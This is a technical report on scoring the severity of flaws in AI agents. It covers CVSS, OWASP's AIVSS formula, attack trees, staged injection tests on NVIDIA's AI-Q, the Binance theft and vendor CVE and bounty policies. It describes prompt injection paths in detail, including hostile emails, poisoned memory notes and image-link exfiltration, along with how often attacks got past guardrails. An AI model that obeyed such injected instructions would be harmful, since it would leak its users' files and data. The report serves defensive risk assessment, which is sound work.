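An ordinary software exploit tends to work every time or not at all, while a prompt injection may work once in fifty attempts. CVSS has no metric for this success rate. Its Attack Complexity metric excludes the number of attempts an attacker needs. The Attack Requirements metric partly covers it, because the value "present" includes attacks that may need several launches, but FIRST's examples are conditions of the deployment, such as winning a race between two processes. An analyst could reasonably treat a model's randomness as such a condition or as part of the flaw itself. In both cases, an attack that succeeds 50% of the time gets the same value as one that succeeds 0.5% of the time.

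The user interaction metric is also hard to rate. If the office assistant reads incoming email by itself, the attack needs no interaction. If the user asks it to answer the email, "passive" fits, since this is ordinary use and the user doesn't knowingly help the attacker. If the user has to approve the outgoing message, the value is "active", because FIRST counts accepting a prompt or warning as active interaction. In the goal manipulation example, OWASP chose "active" because the attacker must hold a conversation with the agent. That looks like a mistake, since the metric covers only people other than the attacker. Correcting it would raise the base score.

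The hardest part is deciding where the vulnerable system ends. FIRST defines a system as computing logic with a coherent function and set of security policies, and adds that a part used only by one system belongs to that system. The office assistant's private memory is therefore part of the assistant. A file server that the whole company uses is probably a subsequent system, even though the assistant has permission to read it. Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database disagreed about much the same boundary when they scored EchoLeak under version 3.1. Version 4.0 replaces the old scope metric with the two sets of impacts, which shows more clearly where the analyst drew the boundary but doesn't make it easier to decide where it belongs.

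OWASP's examples have this problem too. In one, a customer service agent passes a hostile message to other agents, which crash. OWASP writes that the first agent "is not compromised; it just passes the message", yet the vector (the string of metric values) gives that agent a high loss of availability. In another, a water treatment agent shuts down a city's supply, and OWASP records no impact on subsequent systems. That is correct only if the pumps and the water supply are part of the agent's own system. CVSS has a value for physical injury to people, but only customers can apply it to the score, so it doesn't affect the base score.

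Analysts must also limit the impact to an outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve. For an agent, that outcome depends on the tools each customer has connected, which the company scoring the flaw may not know. CVSS scores one flaw at a time, which leaves open how to rate a whole attack path.

### The AIVSS formula

OWASP starts from the idea that an agent's capabilities multiply the harm from a technical flaw. It gives the example of a database flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0, which it considers dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

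Huang (2026) announced AIVSS v0.8, the current version, on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS v0.8 takes a CVSS version 4.0 score as input and does not accept version 3.1 scores, so neither of EchoLeak's two published scores can be used. The assessor then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. The table gives OWASP's definitions in shortened form.

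| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Read and write, but tightly restricted | Broad and powerful, such as cloud accounts |
| Natural language | Structured inputs only | For search and answering questions | Directly drives plans and tool calls |
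| Context | Takes no account of its surroundings | Narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits |
| Opacity | Complete records | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory for one session | Long-term memory |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on other roles as it runs |
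| Multi-agent | Works alone | One or two known partners | Complex networks of agents |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools, or write and run code |

The sum of the ten values, the factor sum, determines how much of the distance between the CVSS score and 10 the agent's capabilities fill:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

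final score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 (the default) if a working exploit or a detailed description exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP explains that a demonstration is almost as dangerous as an attack, because many exploits against agents are plain text that anyone can reuse and because other AI systems can turn a description into a working exploit.

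The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The default is 1.00, so defences lower the score only if the assessor demonstrates that they work. The result is rounded to one decimal place and placed in one of the same four bands that CVSS uses.

### The memory manipulation example

In OWASP's example of memory manipulation, a disgruntled employee poisons the document database of a company's public relations agent, and the agent leaks internal data. The attacker is an insider with high privileges, which lowers the CVSS score to 5.8. The score would be higher if a stranger could plant the same content by email, because the attack would then require no privileges.

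The agent scores 1 for autonomy, natural language, context, opacity, persistence and self-modification, 0.5 for tools, non-determinism and multi-agent interaction, and 0 for identity. These factors sum to 7.5 out of a possible 10, or 0.75. The flaw's starting score of 5.8 is 4.2 below the maximum of 10, so the uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.06. With no mitigation, the final score is 8.86, which rounds to 8.9 and moves the flaw from medium to high severity, just below critical.

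Some of these values are doubtful. OWASP gives self-modification the maximum value because the agent "modifies its own knowledge base context through RAG retrieval". But retrieving a document doesn't change the agent's tools or code, so under OWASP's definitions the value should be 0, which would reduce the final score to 8.4. OWASP also counts the persistence of the poisoned data twice, once in the integrity impact, which it rates high because the memory is permanently corrupted, and again in the persistence factor.

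The office assistant's score depends a lot on how the definitions are interpreted. It clearly gets 1 for autonomy, natural language and persistence, and 0 for identity and multi-agent interaction. Its tools are neither tightly restricted nor especially powerful, so they could get 0.5 or 1. Context, non-determinism and opacity could also get either score. Self-modification gets 0 under the definitions, but 1 if saved notes count, as they did in OWASP's example. The factor sum could therefore be from 5 to 8. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.8, that gives a final score between 7.8 (high) and 9.1 (critical).

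### Ten examples, two bands

OWASP scores one example for each of its ten core risks, always with a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation.

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | Uplift | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent orchestration | 9.4 (critical) | 9.5 | 0.6 | 10.0 (critical) |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 (critical) | 9.0 | 0.5 | 9.9 (critical) |
| Supply chain | 9.3 (critical) | 6.5 | 0.4 | 9.7 (critical) |
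| Access control | 8.7 (high) | 8.0 | 1.0 | 9.7 (critical) |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 (high) | 8.0 | 2.3 | 9.4 (critical) |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 (high) | 7.5 | 1.9 | 9.3 (critical) |
| Critical systems | 6.9 (medium) | 7.5 | 2.3 | 9.2 (critical) |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 (medium) | 7.5 | 3.1 | 8.9 (high) |
| Untraceability | 5.3 (medium) | 6.5 | 3.0 | 8.3 (high) |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 (low) | 6.5 | 5.0 | 7.1 (high) |

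The lowest CVSS scores rise the most because they are furthest from the maximum of 10. Goal manipulation gains 5.0 points and tool misuse only 0.5, even though the agent in the tool misuse case has the higher factor sum (9 versus 6.5).

The only reversal in the order of findings here is that cascading failures overtakes identity impersonation, although OWASP says that this process can "significantly reshuffle" the order. The bands change much more. The CVSS scores cover all four bands, whereas the AIVSS scores are all high or critical, so a team that sorts its work by band loses most of the distinctions it had.

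Each of these scores applies to a specific scenario, not to a kind of risk in general. Goal manipulation ranks last here because the agent in that scenario only gives inaccurate answers, but OWASP contributors ranked it among the three most severe risks in a December 2025 survey.

The examples also leave it unclear whether the factors describe the agent or the attack. The definitions describe what an agent can do, but the supply chain agent gets 0 for natural language because language "plays no role" in the attack. Two flaws in one agent could therefore have different factor sums.

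### How trivial flaws get high scores

With a factor sum of 6.5, the lowest in any of the examples, and the default multiplier, the capabilities fill about 63% of the distance to 10. The formula before mitigation then simplifies to:

score = 0.37 × CVSS score + 6.3

The smallest possible flaw in such an agent, with a CVSS score of 0.1, gets a severity score of 6.3, so no flaw can be rated low. Flaws with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more are rated high, and those with 7.2 or more are rated critical. The formula would give 6.3 even to a finding with a CVSS score of zero, which means no impact.

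The minimum score is about 0.97 times the factor sum. The agent in the orchestration example has a factor sum of 9.5, so its minimum score is 9.2 and every flaw in it is rated critical.

OWASP's database example is a fair argument for raising some scores. A database flaw is worse when the agent can email what it reads, and a factor sum of 5 raises that flaw's score from 8.0 to 9.0. But the argument depends on the flaw giving the attacker some control over the agent. If a flaw reveals only which version of a program the agent runs, the agent's ability to send email adds little to the harm. The formula still raises the score unless the assessor sets the irrelevant factors to zero. OWASP did this for the supply chain attack but does not require it.

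### How mitigation caps the score

The highest possible score before mitigation is 10, so a strong mitigation limits any flaw's score to 6.7 (medium) and a partial one limits it to 8.3 (high). The table shows the results for an agent with a factor sum of 6.5 and the default threat multiplier.

| CVSS score | Weak or no mitigation | Partial | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.3 (medium) | 5.3 (medium) | 4.2 (medium) |
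| 2.1 | 7.1 (high) | 5.9 (medium) | 4.7 (medium) |
| 5.8 | 8.4 (high) | 7.0 (high) | 5.7 (medium) |
| 9.3 | 9.7 (critical) | 8.1 (high) | 6.5 (medium) |

With strong mitigation, every flaw in this agent is rated medium, from the most trivial to one that allows a complete takeover. The worst flaws also score lower than they did under CVSS, although OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor".

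In the water treatment example, shutting down a city's water supply scores 6.1 with strong mitigation, while a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 in the same agent scores 7.3 with no mitigation. A team that followed the bands would fix the trivial flaw first. That might be defensible if the mitigation made the shutdown almost impossible, but then the score would be measuring likelihood, because the shutdown would be just as bad if the mitigation failed.

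OWASP sets the minimum at 0.67 because agents behave unpredictably, so no mitigation can remove all the risk. This is a good reason for a minimum above zero, but not for choosing 0.67 over 0.5 or 0.8. OWASP calls the value a provisional anchor, chosen by consensus among the framework's designers, and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work.

The score depends heavily on whether mitigation is rated "strong", which OWASP defines as validated and consistently enforceable under real conditions. OWASP doesn't specify an attack success rate that separates strong mitigation from partial. In the tool misuse example, rating mitigation as strong lowers the score from 8.2 (high) to 6.6 (medium), whereas all ten capability factors together changed it by only half a point.

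Mitigations can also count twice, as when human approval lowers the autonomy factor and might also count as a mitigation. CVSS handles defences more precisely, because a customer changes only the judgment that a defence affects. If a defence removes an impact completely, the customer can record that, with no fixed limit on how far the score falls.

### Arithmetic on ordinal scores

OWASP warns that its scores, like the CVSS bands, are ordinal. It tells assessors not to average scores and to treat all scores within a band as equivalent. By that rule, the rise from 9.4 to 9.9 for tool misuse makes no practical difference because both scores are in the critical band. OWASP is preparing a companion method that uses decision trees to choose a response.

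The warning is about the formula's output, but the same problem affects its inputs. The formula subtracts a CVSS score from 10 as if the difference were a real quantity, although FIRST produced the scores by spreading an expert ranking over fixed bands. It also adds up the ten factors, which treats the step from no memory to session memory as equal to the step from a fixed account to limited switching. Although the arithmetic is consistent, it can't make the inputs more exact, as OWASP may suggest when it writes that the decimals reflect the "mathematical rigour" of the calculation.

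The band rule is a problem for scores near a boundary, because OWASP says that a difference across a boundary is still meaningful. Memory manipulation is rated high at 8.9, but a score of 9.0 would be critical. Half a point more on any one factor would have raised its score to 9.1.

### When to restrict the agent instead of patching the flaw

When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises restricting the agent rather than concentrating on the flaw. A company could give the agent less autonomy or fewer tools, shorten its memory, or have people oversee more of its work. OWASP adds that patching alone won't materially reduce the risk as AIVSS measures it.

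Goal manipulation is the only one of the ten examples whose uplift (5.0) exceeds its CVSS score (2.1). Reducing the CVSS score to 0.1 would lower the final score from 7.1 to 6.3. The company could also reach 6.3 by limiting the assistant's memory to one session and having a person approve its actions. OWASP gives memory manipulation as a second example where the agent should be restricted, although its uplift (3.1) is well below its CVSS score (5.8).

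The claim about patching results partly from the formula. Since no flaw in this agent can score below 6.3, a partial repair can't lower a flaw's score much. A complete repair removes the flaw, so it no longer gets a score. If a bug in a software library makes an agent leak data, the company should still fix the library.

The advice is much stronger for prompt injection, which no patch reliably stops. Like Meta's Rule of Two, the advice doesn't depend on preventing every attack. Restrictions also protect against undiscovered flaws.

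However, the score is a poor guide to which restriction to choose. In the goal manipulation example, the tools factor is already 0, so removing tools would not lower the score. Four of the 6.5 points come from natural language, context, non-determinism and opacity, and most of those are hard to remove from an agent built on a language model. The flaw would still score 5.2 even if the agent had no autonomy, memory or self-modification.

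When an agent has a severe flaw, restricting the agent lowers its score too little. If the company in the tool misuse example reduced every factor to 0, the score would fall only from 9.9 to 9.4, yet an agent that cannot run code or reach internal systems could hardly infect them. To reflect that, the assessor would have to rescore the flaw in CVSS with lower impact values.

OWASP publishes a matrix of the factors that matter most for each risk. For tool misuse, these are autonomy, tools and natural language. But the formula gives them no extra weight, so tightly restricting a powerful set of tools takes off the same half point as improving an agent's logs from untraceable to partial. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.8, either change lowers the final score by about 0.2, even though restricting the tools might prevent a theft and better logs would only help investigators afterwards.

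## How can a whole attack path be rated instead of a single flaw?

CVSS and AIVSS score one flaw at a time, but stealing a file from the office assistant takes several steps. To rate the whole theft, an analyst first has to set out how the steps fit together. An attack-defence tree is a diagram that shows this, with the harm at the top (the root) and the steps leading to it branching out below.

### A tree for stolen files

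Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, connect steps in three ways. OR joins alternatives, any one of which is enough. AND joins steps that must all succeed, in any order. Sequential AND joins steps that must succeed in a fixed order. Defences attach to the steps they make harder. A small tree for the office assistant might look like this:

- Root: a stranger obtains a confidential file (sequential AND)
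  - First, hostile instructions reach the model's context (OR)
    - The stranger emails the assistant. Defence: accept email only from known senders.
    - The stranger edits a shared document that the assistant later finds. Defence: restrict who can edit it.
    - A poisoned note comes back from memory. Defence: delete notes from untrusted sources.
  - Then the model follows the instructions. Defence: train the model to resist injection.
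  - Then the file leaves the company (AND)
    - The file search can open the file. Defence: limit the search to files the task needs.
    - The messaging tool can write to the stranger. Defence: allow only approved recipients.

Blocking emails from strangers removes only one of the three ways to start the attack, so the theft is still possible. Restricting who the messaging tool can send to stops the theft however the attack starts, because every path in the tree requires that tool.

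That conclusion holds only for the paths the analyst thought of. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image in Copilot's answer, a route this tree omits. Adding that route would create an alternative to the messaging tool, so a list of approved recipients would no longer be enough.

### Chained and repeated attempts

If the analyst knew each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded, multiplying those chances would give the chance that the whole path succeeds. As an invented example, suppose 60% of a stranger's emails reach the model's context, the model follows the instructions in 10% of those, and the file gets out in half of the cases where the model follows them. Each email then has a 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 3% chance of success.

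Even with a 3% success rate, the stranger is likely to succeed eventually by trying repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 of 100 attempts fail is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. For n attempts with success rate p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Defence | One attempt | At least one success in 100 | At least one success in 1,000 |
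|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| A better model, which follows 1% of the instructions it reads | 0.3% | 26% | 95% |
| Approved recipients only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the better model, the stranger needs ten times as many emails for the same chance of success. The recipient list removes a step that the path requires, so one factor in the multiplication becomes zero and more attempts don't help. Design rules such as Meta's Rule of Two rely on this arithmetic, but the factor is zero only if the list works and the file has no other way out.

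Real attempts are rarely independent, and assuming they are can make the estimate too high or too low. The 3% might be an average over 100 companies, where the email always works on three because of their setup and never works on the rest. Sending the same email 100 times to one company chosen at random would then have a 3% chance of succeeding at least once, not 95%. A company might also block the sender after a few attempts.

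Attackers learn from what works. In the public competition on indirect injection, the organisers reran attacks that had already worked once, and these succeeded far more often than the average attempt.

The steps within one attempt can also depend on each other. An email that passes a filter because it reads like a company procedure may persuade the model for the same reason. If the filter and the model would each stop 90% of malicious emails, multiplying their 10% failure rates gives an attack success rate of 1%. But if the same emails get past both, the true rate is 10%.

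### Scoring a path with CVSS

Analysts rarely have such probabilities, especially for a system that nobody has built yet. Nagaraja and Bahsi use CVSS ratings instead. Their example is a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians and draws on health records. They build a tree for each of three harms: manipulated medical guidance, leaked records, and loss of access to records.

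They divide each path into a precondition (the foothold an attacker needs first), an execution step (the attack itself) and an impact. Each leaf, meaning a step with nothing below it, gets an exploitability score from CVSS version 3.1:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

CVSS assigns a fixed weight to each value of these metrics. The highest score is 3.89, for an easy attack that works over a network and needs no account or action by a user. Because a planned system has no known flaws, Nagaraja and Bahsi use the ratings of published flaws that resemble each step. If several flaws fit a step, they use the most exploitable one.

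They combine the leaves as follows:

- OR takes the highest score, since an attacker will choose the easiest alternative.
- AND takes the lowest score, since the hardest step limits the attacker.
- Sequential AND takes the lower of the precondition and execution scores. Before comparing them, the analyst sets the attack complexity of the execution step to the value that most of the preconditions have. A tie counts as high complexity.

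Impact is scored only at the root because the same hijacked session, which is equally easy to exploit in either case, could lead to bad medical advice or to leaked records. Scoring impact at every step would also count the same damage several times along one path.

### The prompt injection branch

In the attack tree for manipulated medical guidance, to inject a prompt an attacker must control what reaches the model. Nagaraja and Bahsi list five ways to gain that control. They score each one, then score it again with defences in place.

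| Precondition | Exploitability | Defence | Exploitability with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack a user's account | 2.84 | Multi-factor login and short sessions | 0.71 |
| Hijack a user's computer | 3.89 | Sessions tied to approved devices | 1.62 |
| Be a malicious user | 2.84 | Tighter permissions for each role | 1.23 |
| Steal an access key | 2.07 | Keys with narrower permissions | 0.90 |
| Intercept the web session | 2.22 | Stricter encryption and certificate checks | 1.62 |

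Without defences, the five preconditions together score 3.89, the highest score among them. Four of the five have low attack complexity, so the execution step also gets low complexity and scores 3.89. The path therefore scores 3.89. At the root, Nagaraja and Bahsi assume a high loss of integrity and no other impact, which adds 3.60. The sum is 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5 (high).

Thirteen of the 15 branches in the three trees score exactly 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to their modelling choices, since most of the attacks they consider are easy to reach over a network and each harm has one high impact. They argue that the scores are more useful for comparing defences than for ranking branches. That is reasonable, but a hospital couldn't use these scores to decide which of the 13 to address first.

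### Which defences lowered the score most?

For the prompt injection branch, the study compares four sets of defences. It rates the cost of each defence from 1 (very low) to 4 (high), based on engineering work, infrastructure, operations and inconvenience to users.

| Defences | Preconditions | Execution | Path | Final score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 (high) | None |
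| Protect users' computers | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 (medium) | 3 |
| Harden all five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 (medium) | 2–3 |
| Prompt guardrails only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 (medium) | 1–3 |
| Harden all five and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 (medium) | 2–4 |

Nagaraja and Bahsi wanted to find which defences reduce exploitability most per unit of cost, but they don't calculate a ratio. The cost levels are ordinal, so dividing by them would mean little. Guardrails alone achieve about three quarters of the largest reduction in the table (1.67 of 2.27 points), and some of them have low cost levels. Human approval has the highest cost level, yet adding it to the hardened preconditions doesn't lower the path score.

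The results are similar for a second branch, in which an attacker manipulates the software that coordinates the assistant's tasks. Controls on execution alone, such as a list of permitted tasks, lower the path score to 1.62. Hardening the preconditions as well does not lower the score further.

These reductions are assumptions, because the study did not attack a working system. In the model, separating instructions from data with delimiters, at cost level 1, is enough to raise attack complexity from low to high and provide the full benefit of the guardrails. The model probably overstates this benefit, because delimiters don't stop injection reliably. Controls such as logging and alerts, which limit the damage without making the attack harder, do not reduce the severity rating.

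The finding that human approval adds nothing comes from scoring a path by its hardest step. If a reviewer rejected half of the harmful actions that got that far, half as many attacks would succeed, however hard the earlier steps were. Taking the minimum probability misses this reduction, which multiplying the probabilities would capture. For the same reason, a path with ten difficult steps can score as high as a path with one.

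The majority rule for attack complexity is harder to defend. Suppose the healthcare assistant also read email from strangers. This would add a sixth precondition, which would score 3.89 and be unaffected by any of the five defences. With the other five preconditions hardened, three of the six would have high complexity and three low. The tie would count as high, and the path score would fall to 2.22. But the score should still be 3.89, because a stranger's email would work as well as before. Nagaraja and Bahsi call the tie rule conservative, even though it makes attacks look harder.

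### Measuring an attack along the way

Another approach is to test how hard each step is rather than assume it. Ghosh and colleagues did this with NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, an agent that searches a user's documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary and writes a report.

Testers normally plant a poisoned document and check the final report. If the attack fails, they can't tell whether the search missed the document or the model resisted it. Ghosh and colleagues therefore inserted attacks at chosen points inside the agent. They put direct attacks into the user's request and indirect attacks straight into the search results, as if the agent had just retrieved them. They then measured the effect at three later stages: the first summary, the refinement and the final report.

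The study created 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each and ran every attack five times. Each of the 2,310 runs was scored at three stages, giving 6,930 risk scores from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 usually meant partial success, so an average score is not quite an attack success rate.

| Attack | First summary | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (user's request) | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Indirect (search results) | 0.38 | 0.17 |

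Indirect attacks lost more than half of their effect during refinement and finalisation. The paper reports that these stages reduced the risk by 68% and 65%, but reductions that large would have left a score of about 0.04, not the measured 0.17. The percentages match the measured score if they are the shares of risk that remained after each stage.

The later stages seem to have given no protection against the direct attacks. Ghosh and colleagues describe these attacks as growing stronger, but a rise of 0.02 is too small to be good evidence of that.

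The entry point may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups of attacks also had different aims. Half of the eight direct scenarios asked for a report about making methamphetamine, so every stage worked on the harmful topic. Many of the 14 indirect scenarios tried to add irrelevant content that a later summary could easily drop, such as a phishing link in a report on cystic fibrosis. A false figure that fits the report might be more likely than a link to remain, so developers can't rely on later stages to remove injected content.

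Averages also hide successful attacks. In 19 of the 22 scenarios, at least one attack succeeded fully. In one of these runs, the agent's report included an image link containing the user's email address, much like the link that leaked data in EchoLeak.

### What the guardrails changed

The researchers then told the final-stage model not to include links or text unrelated to the topic. In the four scenarios they retested, this roughly halved the average risk score, but each scenario still had at least one fully successful attack. An attacker who can try repeatedly would still have a good chance of succeeding. The researchers did not measure whether the instruction made the reports less useful.

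A second experiment used 2,200 harmful requests, 200 in each of 11 categories such as violence and hate. Without added defences, 24.0% succeeded. Adding safety rules to the prompts and a small model to screen the final stage cut this to 3.7%, or about 80 successful attacks. The defences also reduced the number of stages that each attack affected. The attacks that still succeeded included requests for personal information and unauthorised advice.

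Language models did much of the scoring in both experiments. In the first, the judge gave the same score as human reviewers on 76.8% of 99 sampled reports, and its average score was slightly lower (0.27 against 0.30). In the second, the three candidate judges agreed with each other only 66% of the time.

AI-Q is also simpler than many agents. It follows a fixed sequence of steps, and its tools can only search, so these tests could not show an attack leading to a payment or a deleted file. The tests also inserted the attacker's text into the search results, so the indirect scores cover only what happens after the agent retrieves a poisoned document. To estimate the risk of the whole path, a company would also need to know how likely that retrieval is.

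### The Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They used an AI tool for one step of the attack path and conventional hacking for the rest. The steps below come from Binance's incident report, as described in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) and *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

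| Date | What happened | What the attackers gained |
|---|---|---|
| June | A wallet engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool | Knowledge of the engineer's role and colleagues |
| September | A fake recruiter got a second engineer to download a coding test containing malware | Control of the second engineer's work computer |
| 20 October | The attackers used an internal AI tool through that computer | Control of two wallet engineers' computers, one of which held a credential for deploying software |
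| 29 October | They used the credential to deploy software and run a malicious script | The ability to send funds from Binance's wallets |
| 29 October, within four minutes | Five wallets sent out 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, and other currencies followed | The money |

Muncaster doesn't explain how the attackers got the AI tool to give them access to the other computers. They may have used prompt injection or access that the tool already had. Either would fit the security expert's view, in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, that the theft exposed failures in workplace AI security.

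A rating of the AI tool alone would have been a poor guide to the severity of this theft. The tool gave the attackers access to two more computers, but the loss depended on the credential stored on one of them and what that credential could reach. In an attack tree, the $6.3 billion loss goes at the root, and the AI tool is one way to complete a step below it.

The attackers may have had other ways to complete that step. In June they had infected the computer of one of the two wallet engineers. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, which closed that route. Four months later the attackers reached the same engineer by another route. Restricting the AI tool would have blocked this second route, but attackers who had already spent months looking for a way in might have found another.

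The theft also shows why attempts aren't independent. The June attack gave the attackers no lasting access, but they learned from it whom to target next. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. If the FBI is right, stopping dozens of suspected threats didn't prevent a very large theft.

Investigators may not know the whole attack path at first. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October mentioned an engineer's compromised laptop, access to a service container (a packaged piece of software) and unauthorised withdrawals. It did not mention the AI tool or the fake interview, which appeared in the fuller report on 3 November. An assessment based on the first statement would have left out the AI tool.

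Binance found no evidence that the attackers had stolen the wallets' private keys. Instead, the attackers submitted withdrawals through the service that signs transactions, much as a hijacked office assistant sends a file through a working messaging tool. Binance has since rebuilt the wallet system and the AI tool, including the tool's access controls, and strengthened the risk controls on its wallet service. The wallet service's risk controls probably matter more, because they could also stop thefts that begin without the AI tool.

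## How are flaws in deployed agents rated in practice?

Suppose the office assistant is a commercial product, and a researcher finds that a stranger's email can make it send out files. The researcher first needs somewhere to report the flaw. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36% of AI vendors offered no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI security in their policies. Flaws described in traditional security terms were in scope 90% of the time, compared with 71% for prompt injection.

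### Who decides whether a flaw gets an entry

Security teams look up known flaws in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, where each flaw has a number, such as CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers. Many CNAs are suppliers that number flaws in their own products. OpenAI is one, and Anthropic became one on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026).

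Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, gets the first chance to assign a CVE number. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, has another CNA assign the number. If the flaw isn't public yet and the supplier finds no vulnerability, the researcher has to go through a dispute process. The assistant's maker therefore has a lot of influence over the outcome but can't veto it.

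To qualify for a CVE entry, a flaw must be a weakness in a product that can be exploited to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should not normally treat the ability to get past an inherently imperfect detection technique as a vulnerability. An email that gets past a prompt-injection filter is therefore not enough for an entry, although the theft that follows may be.

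CNAs also may not count general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability. Microsoft reports that the plugin marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program launched in January 2026, contained 336 malicious plugins, including credential stealers posing as trading bots. Plugins like these would probably get no CVE entries, however much damage they did.

### Hosted services and model behaviour

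A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can't refuse to assign a CVE number solely because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI, and the CVE catalogue has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. OpenAI (2025) nevertheless says it will generally not reserve numbers for flaws on its own servers, possibly because customers have nothing to install when OpenAI fixes them. But the CVE Program recommends an entry when a flaw could cause significant harm or when other people need to act, and a flaw in a hosted agent could easily cause significant harm.

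Practice varies on whether flaws in hosted agents get a catalogue entry. EchoLeak has one even though Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. A flaw in OpenAI's hosted agent Operator also has one, published in July 2025, four months before OpenAI's policy. If a supplier leaves out flaws in its hosted services, its customers can't tell from the catalogue whether their data was ever at risk.

OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behaviour from its CVE policy. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends this kind of boundary by comparing a model to a database. If a badly written website lets an attacker query its database, the flaw is in the website, because the database is working as designed. Similarly, responding to a hostile prompt is normal behaviour for a model, and the application around it should have limited the consequences. A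 CVE entry stating that a model is open to prompt injection would give users nothing to patch. NVIDIA allows one possible exception for weights deliberately poisoned in training, because users can identify and track the affected file. A working group reporting to the CVE Board (2025) also found that most issues arise in the applications of models.

The argument works well for the stolen files, since the assistant's maker can restrict the messaging tool whichever model it uses. It is weaker if it means that models barely differ, because attack success rates varied widely between models in the public competition on indirect injection. That variation would matter to anyone buying an agent, but a catalogue of discrete flaws is a poor place to record success rates.

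### Who gives the score

A catalogue entry doesn't have to include a severity score. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) used to add its own score to every entry, even those the CNA had already scored, so EchoLeak has two. NIST (2026), which runs the database, stopped doing this routinely on 15 April 2026. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST had a backlog it couldn't clear. It now adds details first to the flaws it considers most important, and anyone can email to request a separate score for a particular flaw.

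Many agent flaws will now have only the score their supplier gives them. Some new entries may have no score because neither the CNA nor NIST has provided one.

### What vendors count and what they pay

Vendors also have their own rules, which decide what they fix quickly and what they pay researchers for. Microsoft announced a severity classification for AI systems in Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). For prompt injection, the rating depends on what the attacker achieves and whether a user has to do anything:

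| Result of the injection | User action needed | Microsoft's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of another user's data, or a privileged action on that user's behalf | None | Critical |
| The same | One or more clicks | Important |
| Changed output only | Not considered | Content-related issue |

Microsoft assesses content-related issues separately, under its responsible AI principles. The distinction matters in practice because Microsoft promises, in its rules for online services, always to prioritise fixing important and critical flaws.

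Microsoft's classification puts extraction of the system prompt out of scope, whatever the prompt contains. This exclusion now looks dated, because a system prompt can contain the kind of detail about an agent's design that Microsoft's red team later used to plan attacks.

Google also pays according to the harm. SecurityWeek reports rewards of up to $20,000 for attacks on its flagship AI products that change a victim's account or data, and up to $15,000 for similar attacks on standard products. For attacks that steal sensitive data, the maximum is $15,000 in either group and $10,000 in a third tier of other products. Microsoft gives data theft and unauthorised actions the same rating, so the two companies would rank some flaws differently.

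An earlier version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* applied the same principle to poisoned training data. An attack counted only if the application used the model's output to change a victim's account or data. Wrong output with no feasible path to harm was out of scope.

OpenAI runs a security bounty and a safety bounty, and its staff can move reports between them. The safety bounty accepts problems that pose real risks but don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. It covers design or implementation issues that lead to material harm, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. A prompt injection might therefore earn a reward without getting a CVE number.

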